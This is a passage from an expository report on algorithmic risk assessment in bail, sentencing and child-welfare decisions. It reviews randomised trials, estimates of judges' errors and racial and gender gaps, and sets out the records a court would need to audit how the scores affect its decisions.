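Pruss argues that these organisational causes explain the tool's failure better than distrust of algorithms does. The case also fits both theories of advice. The two words could mean either low or high risk, so judges learned little about the offender from them. They did not recommend a sentence, so they offered no protection from blame. The commission's early analysis found no effect on sentencing. Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview. Those who agreed were probably more familiar with risk tools than most judges, so the sample is unlikely to exaggerate how little judges knew.

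When Garrett and Monahan surveyed judges in Virginia, a strong majority agreed that sentences for eligible offenders should take the risk of reoffending into account. A sizable minority were very uncomfortable with risk assessment, and one judge compared it to visiting psychics. A strong majority also said that their areas lacked adequate alternatives to prison, and the sentencing data showed that alternative sentences were more common where more treatment was available locally. A judge may therefore believe a low score and still send the offender to prison because no program is available.

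A tool that every judge ignores doesn't change racial disparities, but one that is used unevenly can. If treatment programs are concentrated in areas with mostly white defendants, low scores will help white offenders more, even if no judge considers race. The gap would narrow if Black defendants had better access to the programs. A gap also widens when the judges who reject lenient advice handle more of the Black defendants, as Albright's earlier draft found in Kentucky. Similarly, Robson (2024), in *Risk Roulette*, criticizes research on individual judges' attitudes for leaving out the laws and procedures that determine how judges can act on a score.

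Pretrial officers, like judges, exercise discretion. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, studied officers who override a tool's recommendations for personal, professional and organisational reasons. If they do this more often for one group, a judge who follows their advice will pass the disparity on.

### Scores as a justification

Some judges use a score mainly to defend a decision. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan interviewed 44 percent of the judges who handled pretrial hearings in the courts studied. These judges had to get through long lists of cases, in hearings that typically lasted about five minutes. They also had to protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and follow the law under public scrutiny. Esthappan found that they referred to scores selectively, to justify punitive decisions that eased these pressures.

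In this account, which resembles the blame theory, the score gives the judge cover for being harsh. If the judge would have made the same decision anyway, the score changes only the explanation, and any racial gap stays the same. But if a high score leads some judges to detain people they would otherwise release, and a low score never makes them more lenient, the score can only increase detention. The gap would then widen if Black defendants had more high scores, and narrow if white defendants did.

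Esthappan also cites a national survey in which 63 percent of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, and 79 percent said they always or often made decisions consistent with the recommendations. Some judges may therefore follow advice they don't agree with, as the blame theory predicts. But judges may overstate how often they follow a tool, and the median judge in Kentucky overrode the default more often than not.

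### Extreme scores and middling ones

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to say. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, instead analyzed transcripts of meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decided whether to investigate 207 reports of child maltreatment. In a randomized trial, some teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether the county would remove the child from home within two years. These teams discussed each report before looking at the score.

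When the score supported their decision, the workers accepted it and moved on. They paid attention to very high and very low scores but dismissed those in the middle. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another described mid-range scores as "useless". The workers had to choose between investigating and closing the report, and a middling score did not point clearly to either. The screen also showed what percentage of children with each score the county was likely to remove, but the workers discussed only the score.

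When the score contradicted their decision, they usually explained it away. They said the tool gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular facts such as alcohol use, and that it did not account for the current allegation. They were right about the allegation, since the tool used only historical records. Eiermann and colleagues found just two cases in which a score changed the decision. The scores were 16 and 20, and both times the team moved toward looking into the report.

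They also found no significant statistical relationship between scores and decisions. That alone doesn't prove that the score had no influence. Even workers who never saw it would tend to investigate high-scoring families if the score reflected the same risks they noticed. The lack of a relationship suggests that the workers' decisions and the scores depended on different things. The transcripts are better evidence that workers rarely changed their minds.

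Child welfare workers in Douglas County reached a decision before seeing the score, much as participants in the most successful condition of Green and Chen's second experiment first made their own estimate. Those participants used the score to improve their answers, while the workers mostly defended theirs. The workers had decided as a group and had detailed information that the tool lacked, so they had more reason to stand by their decision. They also had little training in how the tool worked, and the recordings began soon after it was introduced, so their habits may have changed later.

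*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. The effects were again concentrated at the top of the scale, but they were larger. When supervisors could see a score, they arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others. Later maltreatment referrals fell, and the trial found no evidence that racial disparities widened.

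Low scores can affect decisions too. Eiermann (2024), in *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact*, examined 121 counties and found that confirmed findings of maltreatment fell by around 1 percent after agencies adopted risk tools for investigations. The decline was concentrated among lower-risk children and among Black and Hispanic children, with no significant change for white children.

If workers respond only to extreme scores, the effect on the racial gap in investigations depends on what share of Black and white children receive those scores, and racial differences among middling scores have no effect. Suppose 10 percent of Black children and 5 percent of white children receive a top score, and seeing it makes workers 20 percentage points more likely to investigate. The investigation rate rises by 2 points for Black children and 1 point for white children, which widens the gap if Black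 families already face more investigations. Low scores that lead workers to close reports can narrow the gap if they prevent more investigations of Black families than of white families.

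## Measuring what a score does to decisions

To test whether a risk score makes bail decisions fairer, researchers have to compare what a judge decided after seeing the score with what the same judge would have decided without it. Court records contain only one of these decisions for each case. The first randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score in a criminal court, in Dane County, Wisconsin, addressed this by giving judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in about half of cases and withholding it in the rest.

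### Why the effect is hard to measure

Most studies of real courts use other cases, often older ones, to estimate what judges would have decided without the score. These estimates are wrong if the kinds of cases have changed, as they did in Kentucky. If a court set cash bail in 30 percent of cases before it adopted a score and 27 percent afterward, the score seems to have lowered the rate by 3 percentage points. But if police had meanwhile stopped booking people for minor offenses, judges without the score might have set cash bail in 35 percent of the later cases, and the true effect would be 8 points.

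The selective labels problem makes it hard to measure whether decisions improved, because nobody sees how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Suppose judges without a score release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of those are rearrested. Judges with a score release 600 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 90 are rearrested. The rearrest rate among released people is 15 percent with the score, down from 20 percent without it, but the judges with the score also detained 100 more people, and whether their decisions were better depends on what those 100 would have done if released.

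Groups of defendants also differ in ways that matter to the decision. Suppose judges set cash bail for 60 percent of the people who would be arrested again if released and 20 percent of those who would not, whatever their race. If half of group A and a quarter of group B would be arrested again, judges will set cash bail for 40 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B. The rates differ by ten points even though judges treat people the same if they would behave the same way. Equal overall rates could also hide unequal treatment. A fair comparison has to be between people who would behave alike, and selective labels make those people hard to identify.

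### The trial in Dane County

The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and covered the hearing shortly after an arrest, where a judge (in Dane County, a court commissioner) chooses between cash bail and a "signature bond", the local name for release on recognizance. A clerk numbered new cases in sequence, and court staff printed the PSA for the hearing only if the number was even. Only the clerk knew which number was next, so prosecutors could not steer cases into one group.

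The printout contained the three PSA results, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation. The recommendation came from a local table called the Decision Making Framework (DMF), the counterpart of the Release Conditions Matrix. The trial therefore measures the effect of the printout as a whole and can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the recommendation, which Albright tried to do in Kentucky. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* that the prosecutor and the defense lawyer also had the printout. Some of its effect may therefore have come through their arguments.

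Random assignment lets researchers use cases without a Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to estimate what judges would have decided, on average, in the other cases if they had not had the PSA. It does not solve the problems of selective labels or differences between groups.

### Sorting defendants by how they would behave

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the trial's first 12 months. They kept only each person's first arrest in that period, which left 1,891 cases, and followed each for a year. Their method sorts defendants into types by how they would behave under each decision the judge could make.

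| Type | After a signature bond | After cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No new arrest | No new arrest |
| Preventable | New arrest | No new arrest |
| Risky | New arrest | New arrest |

They divided the cases in the same way for missed court dates and for violent arrests. They also split the preventable cases in two, depending on whether bail of up to $1,000 would be enough.

The effect of the PSA on a type is the difference between two probabilities. For safe defendants, it is

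P(cash bail with the PSA | safe) − P(cash bail without the PSA | safe)

A useful score would make this number negative and the equivalent number for preventable defendants positive. For risky defendants, it is debatable which sign is better, because cash bail burdens them without preventing anything.

Under what Imai and Jiang call "principal fairness", decisions are fair if, within each type, every group has the same chance of cash bail. In the example of groups A and B, judges' decisions could be fair in this sense despite the ten-point gap. To see whether a score makes decisions fairer, the researchers measure the gap within each type with and without it. If judges set cash bail for 25 percent of safe non-white men and 20 percent of safe white men without the score, and for 24 and 16 percent with it, the score has widened the gap from 5 to 8 points. By this definition, it has made decisions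 less fair, even though judges set cash bail less often for safe men of both groups.

A judge can't see a defendant's type and has to work from the file. If police stop one group more often, more of its safe members will have long records, and a judge who applies the same rule to every record will set cash bail more often for them than for safe members of other groups. Under principal fairness, that is unfair. Something similar happened with false positives in the COMPAS dispute. This is a strength if the aim is to detect unequal burdens rather than biased judges. The types also depend on recorded arrests, which biased policing can distort.

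### What the method assumes

Nobody ever sees a defendant under both decisions, so the types have to be estimated. Imai and colleagues make five assumptions:

- Chance determined which cases came with a PSA.
- The PSA could change a defendant's behavior only by changing the judge's decision.
- A PSA in one case did not affect the decision in another.
- Cash bail never makes a new arrest or a missed court date more likely.
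- Among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, the judge's decision was unrelated to how they would behave.

With all five, the calculation is simple for defendants of the same age and sex with the same charges and history. If 30 percent of those given signature bonds are arrested again, then 70 percent of all such defendants are safe. If 20 percent of those given cash bail are arrested again, then 20 percent are risky, and the remaining 10 percent are preventable. By this method, about 67 percent of the defendants in the trial were safe with respect to missed court dates, 13 percent were preventable and 20 percent were risky.

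The trial's design guarantees the first assumption. The last is the most doubtful, because judges sometimes heard about a defendant's job, family or years in the community, which the data do not include. If judges were more lenient with people who had steady jobs, and those people were also more likely to return for their court dates, the estimated types would be wrong. Imai and colleagues repeated the analysis while allowing for hidden influences of various strengths. The results changed little, though those for women became very uncertain.

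The fourth assumption would fail if raising the bail money pushed someone into financial trouble and then into crime. The third may not hold either, because the same judges handled cases with and without a PSA. A judge who learned from the printouts which facts mattered could have used that knowledge in the other cases, which would shrink the measured effect. A check found no sign that PSAs at one day's hearings influenced decisions at the next, but it could have detected only a large influence and might have missed slow learning over months.

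### Little change by race, a possible change by gender

The counts that Imai and colleagues published give these rates of cash bail.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 25.2% of 943 | 25.6% of 948 |
| Non-white men | 28.7% of 366 | 29.9% of 368 |
| White men | 24.1% of 381 | 26.6% of 376 |
| All men | 26.4% of 747 | 28.2% of 744 |
| All women | 20.9% of 196 | 16.2% of 204 |

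The PSA hardly changed how often judges set cash bail. Imai and colleagues tested for racial differences only among men, because the trial included too few women, and found no significant effect of the PSA on racial fairness for any type or outcome. The gap in raw rates between non-white and white men went from about 4.5 percentage points to 3.3, but the margin of error on that change is around 9 points either way. The trial's first year could therefore have missed a sizable effect in either direction, and it could not have detected one as small as the roughly one-point effect in Green and Chen's first experiment.

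The gender gap did seem to grow. Judges were already more likely to set cash bail for men than for women of the same type, and the PSA appeared to make them more lenient toward women and somewhat stricter toward men who were not safe. The raw gap rose from 5.5 to 12 points. The increase was statistically significant for some types when the outcome was a new violent arrest, but only 400 of the defendants were women and only 109 defendants of either sex had such an arrest. Imai and colleagues also examined two dozen combinations of type, outcome and group, so a few significant results could be due to chance. They call the evidence suggestive and add that something correlated with gender might explain it.

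### Comparing the judge, the score and both together

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly updated version of the same 1,891 cases to test whether the PSA reduced mistakes. It defines a mistake only by what the defendant would do if given a signature bond. A false negative is a signature bond followed by a new arrest, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again if given a signature bond.

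This lets them drop the two most doubtful assumptions, about hidden influences on the judge and about cash bail never making things worse. But they can no longer distinguish preventable from risky defendants, so cash bail for a risky person counts as correct even though it prevents nothing.

The earlier example of 1,000 defendants shows how they deal with selective labels. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, so about the same number of people in each would stay out of trouble if released. Judges without the score released 560 such people, and judges with it released 510. The other 50 must be among the people whom the judges with the score detained, even though nobody can say which ones they are. The score therefore added 50 false positives. It also removed 50 false negatives, since the number of released people arrested again fell from 140 to 90. If both mistakes are equally bad,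 the score made no difference overall. In general,

change in false positives = correct releases without the score − correct releases with it

Nobody knows how many false positives there were in either group, but the change can be calculated from the people whom judges released.

In Dane County, 52.4 percent of cases without the PSA ended in a signature bond and no new arrest. With the PSA, the figure was 53.1 percent, so false positives fell by 0.7 points. False negatives fell from 22.4 to 21.3 percent. By this rough calculation from the published counts, judges with the PSA made slightly under 2 fewer mistakes per 100 cases, with a margin of error of about 7 either way. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for defendants' records and also found no significant change, overall or among white defendants, non-white defendants, men or women.

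Judges did respond to the PSA, however. Counts in Ben-Michael and colleagues' 2024 preprint show how often judges set cash bail under each recommendation. Court staff calculated the recommendation even in cases where the judge was not shown the PSA.

| Recommendation | Cash bail when the judge did not see it | Cash bail when the judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
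| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |

Judges' agreement with the tool's recommendation rose from 69.9 to 75.5 percent, an increase well beyond what chance would explain. Judges became more lenient with some defendants and harsher with others, and the two changes canceled out in the overall rate of cash bail. Anyone who looked only at that rate would have concluded that judges ignored the tool.

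### How the score would do alone

The PSA alone did not decide any case in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. The range comes from the cases in which the judge and the PSA recommendation disagreed. Among the 943 cases that judges decided without seeing the PSA, there were 195 in which the tool recommended cash bail and the judge gave a signature bond, so the outcome on a signature bond is known. In another 89, the tool recommended a signature bond but the judge set cash bail, so that outcome is unknown.

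If 60 of the 195 were arrested again (an invented figure), following the tool would have meant needless cash bail for the other 135. It would also have spared some of the 89 needless bail, but even if it had spared all of them, there would have been 46 more false positives overall. The effect on all mistakes is less certain, ranging from 14 fewer to 164 more. The researchers narrow these ranges by combining the cases with and without a PSA.

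According to the preprint, the PSA alone would have produced substantially more false positives than the judge, overall and among non-white defendants and men. For non-white defendants, its total error rate was also significantly higher than that of judges who decided without it. For new arrests, the data favor the judge over the tool if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in an arrest. At lower ratios the comparison is inconclusive, and the tool did not come out ahead at any ratio tested. The tool alone also made significantly more mistakes when the outcome was a missed court date or a violent arrest.

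Angelova and colleagues found that most judges did worse than an algorithm, which seems to contradict this result, but they compared judges and the algorithm at equal numbers of releases. In Dane County, the tool recommended cash bail for 36 percent of defendants and judges set it for 25 percent, so the tool was bound to produce more false positives unless it ranked people much better than judges did. Those extra false positives may result as much from where the county set the cutoff in its table as from the score. Imai and colleagues also concluded that the recommendations were probably too harsh unless a new crime is far worse than needless cash bail.

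Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried Llama 3, an open-source language model now well behind the best ones, on the same facts that go into the PSA. It too set cash bail needlessly more often than the judge did. They then looked for when a judge should see the PSA. The best rule they found showed it only when the defendant had the violence flag and fairly high scores for both missed court and new arrests. Even this rule would have reduced mistakes by only about one per 100 cases compared with never showing the PSA.

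### The final results

The analyses above cover about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. Danser and colleagues summarised the final results for the county in January 2024, covering the full 30 months of cases with two years of follow-up. These results confirm that the PSA moved decisions modestly toward its recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new arrests, 45 percent received a signature bond when the judge had the PSA, compared with 58 percent when the judge did not. Bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

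These changes had no detectable effect on later outcomes. New arrests occurred in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it. Missed court dates, violent arrests, days in jail before the case ended and the measures of racial fairness showed no significant differences either. Danser and colleagues conclude that the PSA brought no improvement and did no harm. The claim of no harm is a little too strong, because their summary gives no margin of error for the racial measures and the trial could have missed a modest effect. The summary also gives no results by gender, so the evidence that the gender gap may have widened still comes from the first year's data.

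They offer two explanations, which they call best guesses. One is that the PSA did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The other is that bail prevented little misconduct. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave after a signature bond but not after cash bail.

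If that estimate is right, hardly any score could have changed the outcomes. Among 1,000 defendants, only 50 would respond to bail. Even if the PSA led judges to correct their decision for one in five of those, the number of people who misbehaved would fall by 10, or one percentage point. A trial of a few thousand cases could easily miss a change that small. Needless bail would still harm defendants, and a score could in principle reduce that harm, but the trial found no change in time spent in jail.

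Dane County started printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody before these findings were available. The county memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) gives the start date as January 3, 2020. From then on, there were no cases without a PSA to use for comparison.

### A larger trial in Utah

The same research group ran a second trial in four Utah counties, and *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests there. The judges made the decision online from the case file, without a hearing. The researchers obtained the whole file, including the police officer's statement about the arrest, so the assumption about hidden influences is much easier to believe than in Dane County. Defendants also had no way of knowing whether the judge had seen a score.

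When Utah judges did not see the PSA, they released only 18.3 percent of defendants without cash bail, although the tool recommended release for about two-thirds. When they saw it, the share rose to 23.6 percent. Nearly all of the increase came from defendants whom the tool recommended releasing. Judges released about 28 percent of these defendants when they saw the recommendation and about 20 percent when they did not. By a rough calculation from the paper's tables, about 16 percent of all defendants were arrested again within two years without the PSA and about 17 percent with it, a difference that chance could explain.

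The PSA thus made judges more lenient overall in Utah but not in Wisconsin. How harsh the judges were to begin with probably explains much of the difference. If judges are harsher than the tool, following it more often means more releases, but if they are more lenient, it can mean more bail.

The paper also proposes a "triage score," which would estimate a defendant's behavior under every available decision. A risk score estimates what a defendant will do if released, but not whether bail would change that. Two defendants might each have a 40 percent chance of a new arrest on release. If cash bail would cut the chance to 10 percent for one and leave it at 40 for the other, there is a case for bail only for the first. A triage score would also allow for "backlash" defendants, who are arrested again only if the judge sets cash bail and whom the Dane County analysis ruled out. Courts could then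 specify how bad they consider each kind of mistake, such as jailing someone who would have been fine either way. The paper sets out a method for evaluating decisions on this basis but does not build such a score for any court.

### Estimating wrongful detention in Virginia

Most courts will never run a randomised trial, and some have no records of what released defendants did. In *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*, Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023) tried to estimate judges' mistakes without either. They used 1,990 records of Black and white defendants in Prince William County, Virginia, from 2016 to 2019. The Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument (VPRAI) recommended detention for 19.1 percent of the Black defendants and 7.0 percent of the white ones, while judges detained 59.5 percent and 45.0 percent, respectively.

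The data do not show who later missed court or committed another offense. The study therefore treats the tool's recommendation and the judge's decision as two imperfect tests for something hidden, much as a doctor might use two unreliable blood tests to estimate how many patients have a disease. The hidden fact is whether the defendant would "fail" if released, by reoffending or missing court. The model has three linked parts:

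- The chance of failure depends on earlier missed court dates, unemployment, a history of drug abuse and earlier violent arrests.
- The tool's recommendation depends on whether the person would fail and on race.
- The judge's decision depends on whether the person would fail, on the recommendation and on race.

An algorithm then finds the values that best fit the recommendations and decisions in the records. It estimates that 17.9 percent of defendants would fail. Among those who would not, it estimates that judges wrongfully detained 39.7 percent of white defendants and 51.4 percent of Black defendants.

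The racial gap depends heavily on the first part of the model, which leaves out race and most of the facts in the file. It treats defendants with the same values on its four factors as equally likely to fail. If Black defendants in the data faced more serious charges, or had more cases pending, and judges detained them for that reason, the model would count the resulting difference in detention as error. The estimates also rely on the assumptions that the tool does better than chance and that each decision is independent of the others, although only 17 judicial officers made all the decisions.

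The model estimates that the VPRAI correctly recommended release for 99.6 percent of the people who would not fail. Combined with its other estimates, this means that about 97 percent of the people the tool recommended detaining would have failed if released, which is hard to believe. In Kleinberg and colleagues' New York data, only a little over half of the released defendants in the riskiest 1 percent missed court. The outcomes are not identical, but the gap between the rates is very large. A likely reason is that the VPRAI uses some of the same facts, such as employment and drug use, that the model uses to define who would fail, so the model's hidden "failure" may be closer to what the tool measures than to what defendants would do.

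The finding that judges wrongfully detained many people is better supported than the exact rates. Judges detained 52.2 percent of all defendants. If 17.9 percent would have failed and judges detained all of them, judges still wrongfully detained another 34.3 percent, or 42 percent of the people who would not have failed. With a failure rate of 30 percent, the minimum would be 32 percent. A similar calculation can't support the 11.7-point difference between Black and white defendants, because that difference depends on how many in each group would have failed. The study also has no cases decided without the VPRAI, so it can't show whether the tool made the difference larger or smaller.

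## What an audit of the whole decision process should examine

Hochstedler Webb and colleagues had to rely on a model because their Virginia data lacked later outcomes. They note that few pretrial data sets are available, which is why many studies use the one ProPublica published in 2016. A court can spare later auditors from guessing at missing data by deciding what to record before judges see their first score. A validation study, the usual official test, needs few of these records because it examines only the score.

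### What a validation study leaves out

*Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments* (Laufer, 2020) describes the pattern that most validation studies follow. Researchers take people released in one place over a certain period and compare how many at each score were arrested again within a year or two. Such studies can reveal faults. One that Laufer cites followed 975 people released in New Jersey and found that COMPAS and another tool, the LSI-R, did not predict consistently across racial and ethnic groups.

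Sonoma County (2023) tested the PSA by looking at how scores were distributed and calculating the area under the curve (AUC) for each outcome. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the bad outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen one who did not. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. These methods can't show what judges did with the scores.

Sonoma County did this work under Senate Bill 36, a state law whose stated purpose is to understand and reduce bias in "pretrial release decisionmaking", although its bias test concerns the tool. The law also requires the state's Judicial Council to publish yearly release rates by gender, race or ethnicity, ZIP code and offense, along with the tool and release framework each county uses (California Legislature, 2019). Release rates by race can show a gap, but finding where it arises requires following cases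 from one stage to the next.

### The stages and their records

| Stage | Records to keep | Problems they can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Each answer, its source and any correction | Wrong data, or more errors for one group |
| Score | The score and the version of the tool, including for cases where the judge did not see it | Poor calibration, unequal error rates |
| Recommendation | The recommendation, with dated copies of the policy behind it | Harsher advice for people whose scores have not changed |
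| Judge's decision | The judge, what they saw and when, the decision, and the reason for any override | Overrides that are more common for one group |
| Detention served | Bail amount, whether the defendant paid, dates of entry and release | Gaps caused by wealth |
| Later outcomes | Missed court dates, new arrests, the verdict, and any supervision or reminders | Mistaken decisions, outdated predictions |

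Errors can enter before anyone calculates a score. *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (Green, 2020) describes a New York inmate who lost a chance of parole in 2016 because a rehabilitation coordinator answered "yes" to a question about "notable disciplinary issues", although the inmate had committed no infractions in ten years. The paper also cites a study in which staff adjusted their answers to get the score they thought was right. They played down risk factors for minority defendants with low-level offenses and played them up for people who had committed sexual or violent crimes. The PSA leaves less room for this because it uses official records, but an auditor should still recalculate a sample of scores from the original files. Such a check might have caught Allegheny County's technical fault sooner.

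Official records result from earlier decisions. Han, Miller and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Causal Framework to Evaluate Racial Bias in Law Enforcement Systems* that researchers need to locate bias within a chain of decisions because reformers can't tell from the final outcome what to fix. For example, a racial disparity in encounters with the police may come from the police or from members of the public who report one group more readily. A court can't correct either problem by redesigning its score, but auditors will miss both if they treat arrest records as a neutral starting point.

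Recommendations can change while the scores stay the same. In New Jersey, after several people released on gun charges were arrested again, the attorney general's office pressed the courts to recommend detention for everyone facing those charges, whatever their predicted risk. The state soon extended the change to more offenses. An auditor who doesn't have the old policy might blame judges for a rise in detention that began with the change in recommendations. An audit should also check what rearrest rate each risk label stands for. Green reports that the highest risk category can correspond to a rate as low as 3.8 percent, and that officials often don't know the rates behind the labels.

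Police may use the score before a judge does. In New Jersey, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*, officers use it at arrest to choose between a summons, which releases the person with a court date, and a warrant, which means booking them into jail. If officers seek warrants more often for one group's low scorers, an audit that begins at the judge's hearing will miss that gap.

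The direction of judges' overrides matters as much as their number. In Cook County, Illinois, judges departed from the tool's recommendations 85 percent of the time and released far fewer people than it recommended. With one juvenile tool, judges often overrode recommendations to release but rarely overrode recommendations to detain, so detention rose.

When a judge overrides a risk score, the recorded reason should be the specific fact that changed the judge's mind, such as "missed court in March," rather than a general label like "flight risk." An auditor can then check whether the score had already counted the missed date, which would be the kind of double counting that Green and Chen's first experiment suggested. The auditor can also check whether the same fact led to overrides for defendants of another race.

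Identical bail decisions can produce unequal detention. Suppose judges set money bail for 300 people in each of two groups, and 200 people in the first group can pay but only 120 in the second. Then 100 people from the first group stay in jail and 180 from the second. The length of stay matters too, since someone who pays within a day loses much less than someone who pays after three weeks.

An audit should compare all of this with decisions made without the score. If a court has no randomised trial, it should at least keep records of its decisions from before adoption and calculate scores for those cases. The auditor can then compare decisions about defendants with the same score before and after judges began to see scores, though other changes in the court may explain part of any difference.

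### Dividing a gap between scores and overrides

An auditor can use these records to work out how much of a gap in detention rates comes from differences in scores and how much comes from differences in how judges treat people with the same score. In this invented example, the policy recommends releasing low scorers and detaining high scorers.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 600 | 500 |
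| High scores | 400 | 500 |
| High scorers detained | 320 (80%) | 400 (80%) |
| Low scorers detained | 60 (10%) | 100 (20%) |
| All detained | 380 (38%) | 500 (50%) |

In a hypothetical court, judges detain Group B at a rate 12 percentage points higher than Group A. Group B has more high scores, and judges override recommendations to release its low scorers twice as often as they do for Group A's. To separate the effect of the scores from the effect of the overrides, the auditor can calculate what the gap would be if judges overrode release recommendations equally often for both groups.

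If judges used group A's override rate of 10 percent for everyone, they would detain 50 of group B's low scorers instead of 100. Group B's detention rate would fall to 45 percent. The auditor would attribute the remaining 7-point gap to the scores and the other 5 points to the overrides. If judges instead used group B's rate of 20 percent for everyone, they would detain 120 of group A's low scorers, and group A's detention rate would rise to 44 percent. The scores and the overrides would then account for 6 points each.

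Both calculations are correct. A high score raises the chance of detention by 70 points if judges detain 10 percent of low scorers, but by only 60 points if they detain 20 percent. Since the share of high scorers is 10 points larger in group B, the scores contribute either 7 or 6 points. The 10-point difference in the override rate affects half of group B but 60 percent of group A, so it contributes 5 or 6 points. One point depends on both differences together, so no calculation can assign it to just one of them. An auditor could report the averages, 6.5 and 5.5, but that is only a convention. Publishing both versions is better, especially when the groups differ more and the two answers are further apart.

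Neither version shows that the score caused 6 or 7 points of the gap, because judges without a score would still have seen the criminal records that gave group B more high scores. Only a comparison with decisions made before the score was adopted could show whether the gap has widened or narrowed. The division still helps the court decide what to investigate. In this case, the auditor should examine why judges overrode the scores in group B, and whether the group's high scores reflect conduct or heavier policing.

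### Scores based on an older bail system

A risk score is based on the assumption that defendants will behave as people with similar records did in the past. If a court starts texting defendants reminders of their hearings, fewer will miss court, but a tool built on older cases will keep predicting the old rate. John Logan Koepke and David Robinson called such forecasts "zombie predictions", a term that Green adopts.

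Suppose 30 percent of defendants with a certain score used to miss court, and reminders cut this to 20 percent. If the county's policy was to recommend restrictions for anyone with a risk above 25 percent, its table will still recommend them for these defendants, even though their risk is now below that line. A validation study that reported only the AUC could easily miss the problem, because the AUC measures how well the tool ranks people, and the ranking stays the same if reminders reduce everyone's risk by a third. Reminders may also help one group more than another, and then a score that used to be calibrated no longer corresponds to the same risk in both groups.

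California law partly addresses this by requiring local agencies to validate their tools at least every three years with their most recent data, or with data from a similar place in the state if they have none of their own. But a court that introduces reminders just after a validation could rely on outdated predictions for almost three years.

If judges give defendants with high risk scores supervision that works, fewer of them will miss court, and the tool will look less accurate in new data than it was. An auditor therefore needs to know who received supervision or reminders, as well as who returned to court.

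### When courts score the same person repeatedly

A judge's decision to detain a defendant before trial can raise that defendant's score at the next arrest. Pretrial detention increases the chance of a conviction, and the PSA adds points for earlier convictions. Two people who behaved the same way can later have different scores because only one was jailed before trial. Laufer argues that validation studies miss such feedback because they treat each assessment as a single event.

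Laufer models the process with a Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each assessment, someone draws a ball at random, and blue means a high-risk label. They then put the ball back along with k more of the same color. If the urn holds B blue balls out of a total of n, the chance of a high-risk label next time is

(B + kX) / (n + k)

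where X is 1 after a high-risk label and 0 after a low-risk one. With k = 1, everyone starts with a 50 percent chance. It rises to 67 percent after one high-risk label and falls to 33 percent after one low-risk label. Later labels change it less because the urn is fuller, so the earliest assessments matter most.

Each person's chance eventually settles at a level drawn from a beta distribution with both parameters equal to 1/k. If labels have little effect (k = 0.1), more than nine in ten people end up between 30 and 70 percent. If they have a large effect (k = 10), about four in five end up below 10 percent or above 90 percent, although everyone began with the same risk.

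This basic version separates individuals more than groups. Each group's average chance of a high-risk label stays where it started, so groups that begin at 50 and 52 percent remain 2 points apart. The gap grows if the tool is biased at every assessment. With k = 1, a tool that always adds 2 points to one group's chance produces a gap of about 5 points by the eleventh assessment. A validation study of first arrests might be too small to detect the original 2-point gap.

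Laufer calls the model's results "purely theoretical". The model assumes that a high-risk label always makes another one more likely, but a label that led to effective treatment could make one less likely. It also gives old and recent events equal weight, whereas the PSA gives more weight to recent missed court dates. But Laufer reports that in data from Philadelphia, longer confinement led to more incarceration later, which suggests that some feedback is real. A court could look for this feedback by linking each person's successive cases and comparing the later scores of similar defendants who came before strict and lenient judges.

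### Official evaluations that included decisions

In its final report on the state's pretrial pilot program, the Judicial Council of California examined releases, new arrests or bookings, missed court dates, and effects by race and gender, as well as the tool itself. The Council reported that the pilot projects had assessed 422,151 people, and it concluded that the data suggested "an overall positive impact".

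The pilots ran during the Covid-19 pandemic, which makes changes in release rates hard to interpret. New Jersey Courts give a similar warning about their own figures. During the worst of the pandemic, indictments fell sharply and jury trials stopped, so defendants waited longer and the jail population rose. Even with a very large number of cases, an evaluator would need a comparison group that faced the same disruption but had no score.

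New Jersey's official report for 2018 also covered what courts did, and it included two results that a validation study could not have found. According to Law360's *Is Criminal Justice Reform Working In NJ?*, 44,383 defendants were eligible for release without bail, and courts ordered only 102 of them to post bail, 90 of whom had first broken their release conditions. But the racial makeup of the jail population hardly changed.

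A jail's racial makeup can stay the same even when far fewer people are detained. If a jail goes from 600 Black and 400 white inmates to 300 and 200, Black people are still 60 percent of the total, though 300 fewer of them are locked up. An audit should report the number and rate of detentions for each group as well as its share of the jail population.

### Testing in stages before adoption

Audits done after a court adopts a risk score often come too late to influence whether the court keeps it. Dane County began printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody four years before the final results of its trial of the tool appeared. Laufer argues that current validation tests are not enough to justify approving a tool.

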